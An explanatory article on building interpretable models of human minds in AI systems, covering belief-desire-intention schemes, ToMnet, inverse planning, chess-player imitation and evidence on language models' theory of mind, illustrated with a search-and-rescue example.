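# Interpretable agent modelling: building AI systems that understand people and can be understood by them

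## What it means to model a person and to be readable

An agent model is the part of an AI system that predicts or explains what a person, or another agent, will do, wants or believes. A self-driving car needs one to predict where a pedestrian will step, and a chatbot forms one of the person typing to it. Deep neural networks can learn such models from recorded behaviour, but they store what they learn as long lists of numbers that people cannot easily read. Interpretable agent modelling means making these models readable while keeping them useful. The observer is the system that holds the model, and the modelled person is the human it describes.

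A rescuer is searching a damaged building with a device that beeps when she comes near a room with an injured person inside. One beep means the person can wait, and two mean the person will die within minutes. She hears two beeps and walks past the door. A software assistant following her movements could explain this in at least two ways. She may have decided against the room, perhaps because she is already on her way to another victim, or she may never have been told what the beeps mean. Her path is the same in both cases, but the assistant should leave her alone in the first and briefly explain the signal in the second. If it does interrupt her search to explain the signal, she also needs some way to see why, or she has little reason to turn back.

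The case comes from *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021), which uses a rescue exercise in the video game Minecraft. The building holds 34 victims, ten of them critical. Critical victims die five minutes into the ten-minute mission, take 15 seconds to treat and earn the player 30 points each. The others take 7.5 seconds and earn 10, so treating a critical victim earns about 50% more points per second. The experimenters withheld some information from some players. One group knew what critical victims were worth but not what the beeps meant. A player from that group who passes the door has the right priorities but doesn't know what the beeps mean.

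Oguntola and colleagues set two requirements for AI that works with people: it must understand humans, and humans must be able to understand it. They judged the second to be even harder. In their view, most deep-network models of other agents met neither requirement, because they reproduced outward behaviour without representing mental states, and people could not see how they did it. The two requirements depend on each other. Explaining advice is of little use if the assistant cannot tell whether a person is uninformed or reluctant. Even if it can tell, it must show how, or the person it advises can only obey or ignore it blindly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes both requirements for conversational AI, which would build a model of its user while helping the user build an accurate model of the AI.

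### Readable to whom

Whether a model is readable depends on who is reading it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine-learning system: those who create it, operate it, make decisions with it, are affected by those decisions, supplied its training data, or audit it. For agent models, three kinds of reader account for most cases.

The developer has time and access to the system's internals, and wants to find out why forecasts go wrong and correct them. An auditor reads the system in much the same way. The teammate acts on the output under pressure. For example, a coordinator who receives a forecast of each rescuer's next move needs the reason for it immediately. Tomsett and colleagues expect the system's inner workings to matter little to someone who only uses its outputs to make decisions. The person being modelled may never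 have asked for a forecast. She wants to know what the system's model of her contains, and to dispute anything that is wrong.

One person can be more than one of these readers. The rescuer, for example, is both a teammate and the person described. A chart of internal activations may suit a developer, but it is no use to a rescuer in a smoke-filled corridor. Readers' interests can also conflict. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a lender who fears that a loan applicant will game a scoring system if she understands it too well. In a rescue team, the person described might be the one who wants to withhold information. A coordinator might want to see "does not know the signal" beside a rescuer's name, but the rescuer might prefer that only she saw it.

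### Theory of mind and the belief-desire-intention scheme

The assistant needs what psychologists call a theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were asking whether chimpanzees have one, wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly and because the system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour.

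How people do this is still in dispute. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) reviews three accounts. According to the "theory-theory", people hold something like a scientific theory of minds, which children revise as evidence comes in. According to the simulation account, people imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires and see what they would do. According to the modular account, the brain has a specialised mechanism, possibly a product of evolution. Engineers could base a system on either of the first two, but the rescuer example shows a weakness in simulation. The assistant knows what two beeps mean, so if it predicts her next move by asking what it would do in her place, it will expect her to open the door unless it first sets its own knowledge aside.

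On one reading that Cuzzolin reports, taking the theory-theory route means choosing a class of cognitive models. The best-known class is belief-desire-intention, or BDI. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed it as an account of how people plan, and programmers later built software agents on it. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, and a desire is what it would like to bring about. An intention is what it has settled on doing, so it doesn't have to decide again at every step. The rescuer may want to save everyone in the building, but at any moment she intends to reach one particular room.

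Oguntola and colleagues turned the scheme into three functions that run in sequence:

- The belief model takes the current belief *b* and a new observation *o* and returns an updated belief: *b*′ = *m*(*b*, *o*).
- The desire model takes the updated belief and returns an intent: *z* = *g*(*b*′).
- The action model takes belief and intent together and returns an action: *a* = *f*(*b*′, *z*).

Suppose the observation is a double beep. If a rescuer knows the code, *m* raises the probability of a critical victim behind the door, *g* returns that room as her intent, and *f* turns her towards it. If she does not know the code, *m* leaves her beliefs about the building unchanged, *g* returns the next corridor, and she walks on. A third rescuer knows the code and believes that the victim is there, but her *g* returns a more urgent destination, so she walks on too. An observer who sees only that a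 rescuer walked on cannot tell whether she didn't know the code or had somewhere more urgent to go. The observer needs other evidence, such as how she reacted to earlier beeps or what her briefing contained, and needs to represent the two explanations separately, which BDI makes possible. BDI is folk psychology, as Oguntola and colleagues acknowledge, and part of its appeal for a readable model is that the model's readers already think in its terms.

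### Predicting an action and representing a mind

A model can predict behaviour well without representing beliefs. In the classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without attributing any belief to Sally. They distinguish *associative* theory of mind, which maps cues to behaviour, from *causal* theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour. An associative model of the rescuer might have learned that players at that point in the corridor usually carry on. Its forecast would be correct but wouldn't help the assistant work out what to tell her.

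Moore and colleagues built a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Two of the missing facts will win it over, but if it learns all four it will choose a different proposal, so the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal. When the game displayed the target's knowledge and values, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well against a bot that responded only to relevant information. When o3 had to discover them by asking, it did no better than chance, while human players did moderately well in both versions. Against human targets, however, o3 was more persuasive than the human players, so a system's ability to influence people is poor evidence that it has a model of them.

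Inconsistency is another sign of a missing model. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) told the language model GPT-4o about a character standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. They varied what he believed was inside each and which fruit he liked. GPT-4o's predictions of which container he would open agreed best with a model of human reasoning. They then posed the same problem as a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. A single theory of how minds work should have given matching answers, but the two sets of predictions correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o also often inferred beliefs and desires to explain an action, then predicted a different action when given those same beliefs and desires. An assistant with this fault could predict that the rescuer will go past the door, then report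 that she knows about the victim and wants to reach him.

The tests date from November 2024, and o3 is an older model too, so neither result describes the best current systems. More recent evidence points to a related gap between answering questions about others and acting on the answers. The position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer et al., 2024) calls the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional. It scores the second by regret, which is the reward the best response to the other agent would have earned minus the reward the system earned. *EnactToM* (2026) measured both abilities on the same coordination tasks. On the hard tasks, seven frontier models answered an average of 45.0% of questions about beliefs correctly, and none could complete a task reliably over repeated runs. Reliable completion is a stricter standard than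 an average score, but there is still a gap when both abilities are measured by averages. Google's Gemini-Pro averaged 63.3% on the questions and 6.7% on the tasks.

*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) disputes the view that understanding people means inferring their hidden mental states. It objects that this view treats the machine as a passive observer that must deduce everything, when people often understand one another by interacting. The objection matters in practice here because an assistant with a radio link could ask the rescuer whether she knows what two beeps mean. However, the assistant would still need a reason to ask that question rather than another, and somewhere to store the answer.

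### Readable from the start or explained afterwards

There are two ways to explain what a model is doing. One is to build the model so that the parts that produce its predictions have meanings people can understand, which makes it interpretable by design. The other is to train an opaque model and then use a separate method to explain its outputs, which is called post-hoc explanation.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against the second approach. A post-hoc explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases misleads its reader in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which those are. Even if the two models agreed on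 every output, the imitation may reach those outputs in a different way. Rudin's example is a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could match the program's predictions using a rule about race that the program never used.

In agent modelling, a mistake of this kind produces the wrong advice. For example, the observer's forecast might rest on signs that the rescuer does not know the code, while the post-hoc account attributes the forecast to how little time she has left. Both explanations fit the forecast, but only the first would lead the assistant to tell her about the beeps.

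Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a criminal record, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. A stream of positions, glances and door-openings does not have meaningful features until somebody defines them, so for models of people any loss of accuracy has to be measured case by case. A readable design also does not guarantee that its labels are faithful, meaning that they match what drives the output.

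Agent models add a further complication because they require two explanations, one of why the observer made its prediction and one of why the person acts as she does. Cuzzolin describes the second as the inverse of the usual problem, since it means explaining humans to machines. A model can explain its prediction accurately and still be wrong about the person. Its explanation may correctly show that the forecast assumes the rescuer doesn't know the signal, when she has known the code all along. If the model is readable, she can see that error and point it out.

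### Fluent assistants and their missing records

Language models have made these questions pressing because they can produce convincing accounts of people on demand. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), members of the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS) research community, review the problem in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. They warn that an assistant may give a plausible account of a person's intentions without keeping a consistent model of them or revising it properly when new evidence arrives. Their example is a personal assistant with access to its user's calendar and email. To organise a busy week, it must distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints, notice when priorities change, and recognise when it understands too little to go ahead without asking.

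Their remedy is to have a language model propose interpretations of what a person says and does, and to record each one in a separate, explicit structure with its evidence, uncertainty and history. For the rescuer, an entry might record that she probably does not know the signal, because she has passed two doors after double beeps, and that this estimate dates from the third minute. If she turns back at the next double beep, the entry should change, and anyone reading the record could check that it did.

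Mirsky and colleagues propose this as a research agenda and do not test the combined design. They belong to the research community whose older tools they recommend. They say those tools might work better now because language models can draft much of the knowledge in a BDI system, which engineers once had to write by hand at great expense, although someone still has to check the drafts. They also warn that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation without identifying its real basis. This works against calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

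*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar position two years earlier. It calls for AI "thought partners" that understand their users, that users can understand, and that share with users an accurate picture of the world. The last condition goes beyond the two requirements of 2021, because a rescuer and her assistant can understand each other perfectly and still fail if both have the wrong floor plan. Collins and colleagues want engineers to build these properties in explicitly, because properties that merely emerge from training for other purposes may be brittle. One of their examples is WatChat, a programming aid that infers which misconception would make a program's output surprising to the programmer, then explains the output in a way that corrects the misconception, much as the assistant would correct the rescuer's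 ignorance of the beeps. They add that anyone can use a model of a person to mislead, surveil or manipulate that person. For example, a record that the rescuer doesn't know the signal lets an assistant help her, but someone who wanted her to keep walking could use the same record.

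## Learning a model of others with a neural network

The simplest way to predict what a rescuer will do is to train a network on recordings of many rescuers. This method, called behaviour cloning, doesn't require anyone to specify what the players wanted or believed. Each moment in the recordings supplies a state *s* (where the player stands, what she has just heard, how much time is left) and the action *a* she took next. The network outputs a probability for every possible action, and training adjusts its weights to minimise the sum of −log *p*(*a* | *s*) over all the recorded moments.

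The double beep shows the weakness of this method. Suppose half the recorded players knew the code and went in, while the other half didn't know it and walked on. A cloned model gives each action a 50% probability, which matches how often the group took each action but is wrong for every individual player. To do better, the network has to infer from a player's actions at earlier doors whether she knows the code.

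### How ToMnet works

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, built a network that uses such evidence. Their system, ToMnet, watches simple software agents move around grids of 11 by 11 squares containing walls and coloured objects. It receives the whole grid and every move, but no information about an agent's goals, its identity or how far it can see. It has three modules, which the researchers trained together:

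- The character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up: *e* = *f*(episode 1) + *f*(episode 2) + … The sum *e* is the character embedding.
- The mental-state net reads the current episode up to the present moment, together with *e*, and produces a second embedding: *h* = *g*(current episode so far, *e*).
- The prediction net takes the current state and both embeddings. It outputs a probability for each next action, a probability that the agent will consume each object, and a map of the squares it is likely to occupy. In the map, a visit *k* steps ahead counts γ^*k*, where γ is below 1, so nearer visits count more.

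ToMnet is trained on many short encounters. In each one, it receives a few episodes from one agent and predicts what that agent does on a new grid. Weights that suited only one agent would do badly on the others, so the weights come to encode what the agents have in common, and the embedding *e* has to encode what distinguishes each agent. In Bayesian terms, the weights act as a prior and the embeddings as an update on it. The update is quick because a new agent's episodes only have to pass through the network, without any retraining. If there are no past episodes, ToMnet predicts what agents in its training population typically do.

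### Five experiments

Rabinowitz and colleagues began with agents whose behaviour could be predicted optimally with a known formula. Each agent ignored its surroundings and chose among five actions (four moves and staying put) with fixed probabilities. A parameter α controlled how uneven those probabilities tended to be. If an agent has taken an action *n* times in *N* observations, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (*n* + α)/(*N* + 5α) that it will take that action next, taking α as the prior weight on each action. After a single observed move to the left, the probability of another is therefore 96% when α is 0.01, but only 25% when α is 3. After training on 1,000 agents, ToMnet's estimates came close to the Bayes-optimal ones without it being given the formula. They were less accurate for agents from a population with a different α from the one used in training.

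The next agents each strongly preferred one of four objects, incurred a small penalty for every move and planned the best route. After observing a single past episode, ToMnet could broadly predict an agent's next move, final object and path on a new grid. In a further test, the movement penalty was 50 times larger for a fifth of the agents, which usually settled for the nearest object. When an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would seek orange from anywhere. When an agent had taken the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet predicted that it would generally take whatever was close. An observer faces the same ambiguity when a rescuer treats the nearest victim, because the rescuer may have judged that victim most urgent or may just be saving time.

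In the third experiment, the agents were themselves neural networks, trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind but had a memory, some saw a 5-by-5 window but had no memory, and some had both. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 new ones. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on the new agents for ToMnet and for versions trained without one or both of the embedding modules.

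| Modules included | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Mental-state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

The drop in action loss from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the typical probability ToMnet gave to the move the agent actually made rose from about 33% to 48%. When the full network was given a different agent's character embedding, the action loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than having no embedding, so the forecasts do depend on the embedding.

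The fourth experiment was a version of the Sally test. Agents had to visit a star before collecting their preferred object, and on one visit in ten the objects changed places as the agent reached the star. An agent with a 5-by-5 window could notice a swap only within two squares. After a more distant swap, it headed back to where its preferred object used to be. ToMnet received the whole grid, including the swap, but no description of what the agent could see. It still predicted that agents would be much less likely to turn back after a nearby swap than after a distant one. But its predictions changed less sharply with distance than the agents' behaviour did, and it overestimated how much distant swaps would affect them. The results were much the same when the training recordings contained no swaps.

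In that experiment, false beliefs could only be inferred from ToMnet's forecasts. For the fifth experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to report where they believed each object was, as probabilities over the 121 squares plus "absent". They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It predicted that an agent would change its report after a swap it could see, but would keep the same report, now false, after a swap it could not see. Its predictions also reflected that agents with wider views could update their beliefs about more distant objects.

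### What stays unreadable

In the experiment with neural-network agents, the character embedding had eight numbers, and the researchers could find little structure in them. They then penalised the network for passing information through the embedding, which pushed it to keep only what helped prediction. Four of the numbers went unused, two separated the kinds of agent, and two separated their favourite objects. The researchers could recognise these groupings because they had built the agents and knew each one's type. Nobody has such labels for a population of rescuers. Even if their embeddings formed clusters, someone would still have to find out what the members of each cluster had in common, and the individual axes might not correspond to anything we have a name for.

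Beliefs can be read from ToMnet only where the researchers trained an output for them, and that training required a record of what the agents believed. The Minecraft exercise has a partial record, because the experimenters knew which players they had told about the beeps, but most workplaces have none. Rabinowitz and colleagues also acknowledge that no system can have an output for every belief a person might hold, and that the agents' reports did not cause the agents' actions. The same internal state produced both, so ToMnet was predicting what an agent would report, which may not be what caused it to act.

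Labels can make intentions readable in the same way. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a ToMnet-style network in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. The network learns from labels that the game supplies. It outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of intentions, such as picking up an onion, so its output cannot include any others.

A more accurate model of an agent is not necessarily easier to interpret. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022) found that Trait-ToM, a successor to ToMnet, predicted false-belief behaviour more accurately than ToMnet did. Trait-ToM stores an agent's character as temporary connection weights, according to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), but these weights are no easier to read than an embedding.

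### A network as interpreter

Rabinowitz and colleagues presented ToMnet as a contribution to interpretable AI. They argued that people understand one another without examining neurons, through simplified models that are good enough for prediction and planning, and that a learned observer could similarly summarise an artificial agent's behaviour in a form people can understand, without changing the agent's design. Their best evidence was the unexpected finding that ToMnet's embeddings split the sighted agents without memory into two groups. When the researchers compared its forecasts for the two groups, they saw that one explored clockwise and the other anticlockwise, following walls by the left-hand or right-hand rule.

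The obvious objection is that this uses one opaque system to understand another. Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation applies here too. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Centaur, a large language model that cognitive scientists fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The paper argues that, without a proposed mechanism, Centaur is heading towards a model of behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity.

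The objection only partly applies to the wall-following case, because anyone can check the claim by watching the agents. People used ToMnet's output to decide where to look, and the explanation they ended up with was a rule they could test without it. A learned observer is useful for finding such patterns, but its embedding alone would not justify telling a rescuer that she doesn't know the code.

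### From software agents to people

Chess allows the same approach to be tested on people at scale, because online platforms keep records of their games. Maia-2, a network trained to imitate human play, has one embedding for each of 11 rating bands, so it does not distinguish between players in the same band. It correctly predicts about 51.5% of the moves of unseen players. Adapting its predecessor to one person took about 5,000 games, or roughly 1,000 hours of play. With only 1,000 games, the adapted model did worse than the unadapted one.

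Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. They first trained Maia-2 on players with long histories, spread evenly across the rating bands, and gave each one a separate embedding. For a newcomer, a second network finds the most similar of these players and blends their embeddings into a starting point. Further training then adjusts only the newcomer's embedding. Accuracy reached 53.2%, compared with 51.9% when they skipped the first stage. It fell when the initial players came from only one part of the rating range, so the initial players need to cover the kinds of people the model will later be used to imitate.

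These gains are small partly because the same player may choose different moves in the same position. Accuracy can also miss what is individual about someone's play. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted embeddings to 16 champions, which raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. They also measured how far the overall pattern of the model's moves diverged from each champion's, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The average divergence fell from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding a search through possible continuations reduced it to 0.101, but accuracy dropped to 26.3%. They caution that the search may simply have smoothed the pattern, so neither measure is enough alone.

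The chess embeddings are hard to interpret as well. On a two-dimensional plot, Tang and colleagues' embeddings run roughly in a line from weaker to stronger players, with some scatter that may reflect style. Their matching network picked the right player out of 1,100 in 89% of cases from about 20 games. A system can thus recognise a person by her behaviour without being able to describe her in terms she could check or dispute.

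### Shortcuts

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, question whether networks that pass theory-of-mind tests represent minds. A network may learn a shortcut, a simple rule that earns a high score without the ability the test was meant to measure. In one experiment, an agent learned to leave food alone when a dominant agent could see it. The agent may have taken the dominant agent's perspective, but a rule based on the dominant agent's position and orientation relative to the food would produce the same behaviour. They list ToMnet's false-belief test among those that a similar rule could pass, but stress that they have not shown that any of these networks used one. They also note that people sometimes rely on shortcuts when reading others.

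For ToMnet, the rule could be that changes beyond a certain distance don't affect an agent's next move, with the distance estimated separately for each agent. The agents saw everything inside a square window and nothing outside it, so distance determined what they knew. The blurred boundary fits such a rule at least as well as it fits reasoning about what the agent saw. A better test would separate distance from knowledge, for example by hiding a nearby change behind a wall. Distance is often a poor guide to knowledge in the rescue building, where a rescuer can learn by radio about a victim three rooms away and miss one behind the next door.

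Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin describe ToMnet-N, their open-source variant of ToMnet, in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). ToMnet-N predicted movements accurately, including in a false-belief test, but they attribute this mostly to pattern recognition and point out that about 10% of the training data consisted of false-belief scenarios. The original ToMnet gave similar results with no swaps in training, so this detail is only a weak objection to it. Their short paper also reports no experiment that would distinguish pattern recognition from inference.

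One way to look for shortcuts is to test a network slightly beyond its training task. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) trained a network on first-order beliefs (where does Sally think the marble is?) until it was almost always right, then tested it on beliefs about beliefs. Average accuracy ranged from about 56% to 79% across six settings, while guessing among the three containers would give 33%, so something the network had learned transferred, though far from perfectly.

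The debate has since moved to models trained on far more human choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy on four experiments when given only a participant's previous choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested fourteen smaller models trained on the same 10.7 million choices as Centaur, keeping the layout of each experiment but masking what participants had seen and the feedback they had received. The masking removed 75.7% of the information the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance, so previous choices alone could not explain their performance.

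Oh and Gobet's tests show that a network can use the right information and still fail in situations unlike those it has learned from. Eight comparable models scored almost alike on new participants in familiar experiments, with losses between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the losses ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best model without this training.

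Research on language models suggests that training data matters a great deal. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning did not give small models a theory-of-mind ability that carried over to new tests. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that several popular theory-of-mind datasets allow shortcuts. Once such cases were removed, reinforcement learning with explicit reasoning generalised better across datasets than the alternatives tested.

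### When to use a learned observer

This approach suits a developer who has recordings of many people doing similar tasks, needs fast forecasts and cannot specify in advance how people differ. Plain behaviour cloning is enough if people differ little or if only the group's behaviour matters. An embedding for each person is worthwhile when past behaviour reveals lasting differences between people. Neither method gives a reason for its forecast that the modelled person can challenge, unless the developer adds labels or changes the design.

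A model with good average accuracy can still have several faults. The easiest check is to swap the embeddings of two people, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did. If the forecasts barely change, the model is predicting what the group would do, not the individual. Oh and Gobet's results suggest that testing on new people in familiar buildings is too easy, so the developer should also hold back whole buildings and types of mission from training. The developer should test team size separately, because *MetaMind* (2026) reports that most learned methods assume a fixed number of agents and fixed roles, and cannot handle new partners or group sizes without retraining.

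Other faults appear during use. A model with a strong prior may keep forecasting typical behaviour for an unusual person however much evidence she provides. A model that treats its own information as hers will predict that she reacts to a victim she could not have detected. The model may also be out of date. Cuzzolin argues that theory of mind should not be trained once and then left fixed, since people develop theirs over a lifetime. If the rescuer learns the code halfway through a mission, an embedding built from her earlier missions will still describe someone who walks past the beeps. The developer will see a run of wrong forecasts at doors with critical victims, but the embedding will not show that they are wrong because she has just learned the code.

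## Inferring goals and beliefs by inverse planning

Inverse planning uses a separate, named variable for each thing a person might want or believe, such as whether a rescuer knows what the beeps mean. The developer lists the goals and beliefs a person might have and uses a planner to work out what someone with each combination would sensibly do. The observer then works backwards from what the person did to the combination that best explains it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as a model of how people understand one another's actions.

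### The calculation

The observer applies Bayes' rule to each possible goal:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the goal seemed before the person moved. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable her movements would be if she had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every goal on the list, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1.

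The likelihood depends on an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that people tend to pick good actions but sometimes pick worse ones:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The parameter β describes how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost always takes the best option.

Suppose the rescuer stands in a corridor, five steps from room A at one end and five steps from room B at the other. The observer considers both rooms equally likely to be her goal. The value of a step is minus the number of steps she will still have to walk to reach her goal, so a first step towards it has value −4 and a first step away from it has value −6. If β is 1 and she wants to reach A, the probability that she steps towards A is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88. If she wants to reach B, the probability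 of that same step is only 0.12. The posterior probability of A is therefore 0.88 after that step, and 0.98 after a second step in the same direction. If β is 0.25, her steps are weaker evidence, and the posterior probability of A is 0.62 after one step and 0.73 after two.

The prior matters too. If a coordinator had sent her to B, the observer might start with only a 20% probability for A. With β at 1, her first step would raise it to 65% and her second to 93%.

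### Adding beliefs

So far the observer has assumed that the rescuer knows what is in each room. Without that assumption, it has to consider her beliefs and desires together and calculate how probable her actions are under each pair. The table shows this calculation for a rescuer who walks past two doors, each after a double beep. The likelihoods are invented for illustration, and the three explanations start out equally likely.

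| Explanation | Chance of passing door 1 | Posterior | Chance of passing door 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the signal and wants to go in | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Knows the signal but does not want to enter, because someone else is more urgent | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Does not know the signal | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.74 |

Her walking past the first door makes it very unlikely that she knows about the victim and wants to go in. It doesn't separate the other two explanations, because both predict that she will walk past, and a more accurate β wouldn't separate them either. What she does at the second door does help, because a rescuer on her way to a more urgent victim should soon reach one, while a rescuer who doesn't know the signal will keep walking past. A record of her briefing would change the prior. If the assistant can ask her something, it can use the table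 to choose a question to which the two remaining explanations predict different answers.

### The food-truck experiments

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested whether people draw such joint conclusions. In their animations, a student leaves his office to find lunch at a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. Campus has only two parking spots for the trucks, and a building hides one of them. In one animation he walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find that truck behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears.

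The researchers' model reaches the same conclusion by treating the student as an approximately rational planner with incomplete information. He sees whatever is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule. He then heads for the food he wants, with a small penalty for each step, choosing each action by the exponential rule above. In the belief-desire-intention scheme, Bayes' rule serves as the belief function *m* and the planner as the action function *f*. The observer starts by treating the student's possible preferences and initial beliefs as roughly equally likely, then works out which of them fit his path.

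In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 such scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed about the hidden spot. In the second, 176 people saw a student's path but not the food carts, and had to infer where the carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with the predictions of their full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

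| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

When the effort of walking was removed from the model, it explained desires less well and beliefs very poorly. A detour reveals what someone hoped to find only if detours take effort. The model based on movement cues matched the belief ratings almost as well as the full model, but its predictions fell mostly into two clusters. The researchers also had to fit its weights separately for each experiment, ten for the first and 48 for the second.

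These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with human observers. They cannot show whether it is right about the person observed, because the student was an animation with no real preferences. Baker and colleagues also left five scenarios out of the analysis because they did not fit the assumption of a rational agent. They acknowledge that people may overestimate how rational others are, in which case a model that matches human judgement would share the error. The experiments are good evidence that readers will find this kind of explanation natural, but weaker evidence that it would be true of a frightened rescuer. An explanation that sounds natural may also be harder to doubt when it is wrong.

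### When an assumed planner beats a black box

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction; Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a robot makes better decisions when it models a person as a planner. In a driving simulation, a robot car started behind a car with a simulated human driver and earned reward mainly for making progress. One version of the robot assumed that the driver was pursuing goals such as avoiding collisions and staying in lane, and learned only how much weight the driver gave to each. The other used a neural network to predict the driver's actions without assuming any goals. Both versions used their predictions to plan the robot's route.

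When the driver planned as the first robot assumed, that robot did best and needed about a hundredth of the data. The network failed to learn from recordings made in advance how to pass the other car. It came close to the planner's performance only when it could collect new data while driving.

Choudhury and colleagues then changed the driver in seven ways to make the assumptions wrong. The assumed planner still did better than the network when the driver had blind spots, disliked having cars in those blind spots, swerved too cautiously or had weaker control of the car. The network did better after 900 samples when the driver's sensitivity to nearby cars depended on direction, and after 500 when the driver looked only one step ahead instead of five. The planner did worst with a driver who panicked and stopped whenever another car came close behind. When they trained both models only on the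 original driver and tested them on the altered ones, the planner did better every time.

A 2020 revision of the paper by Swamy, Schulz and colleagues reported different results. They had realised that most wrong predictions in the original task still led to the right plan, because those predictions had the driver moving out of the robot's way. In the new task, the robot had to merge in front of a human driver, who would make room if it tried. The network did not learn this even from its own driving, because it began by waiting for the other car to pass, so it never saw the driver make room and had no reason to try merging. It matched the planner only after the researchers gave it examples of successful merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

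With altered drivers, the network caught up in most cases but did not outperform the planner. This was partly luck, because the planner wrongly predicted that an aggressive driver would slow down. The robot therefore merged early, which happened to work well over a longer period than it could plan for. Swamy and colleagues still expect black-box models to perform better in general, given enough data of the right kind.

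All the drivers in both versions were simulated, so the sample counts will not carry over to people, though the difficulty with merging probably will. An assistant that starts to interrupt rescuers has the same problem as the merging robot, because recordings of people working without interruptions don't show how they respond to one. An assumed planner can still make a prediction, because when a rescuer learns what two beeps mean, her belief changes and the planner computes a new route. A developer who has little data, or who wants the system to do something new, therefore has good reason to start with a planner. A learned model is the better choice when plenty of relevant data is available and people clearly don't behave as the planner assumes.

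### Readable parts and fragile assumptions

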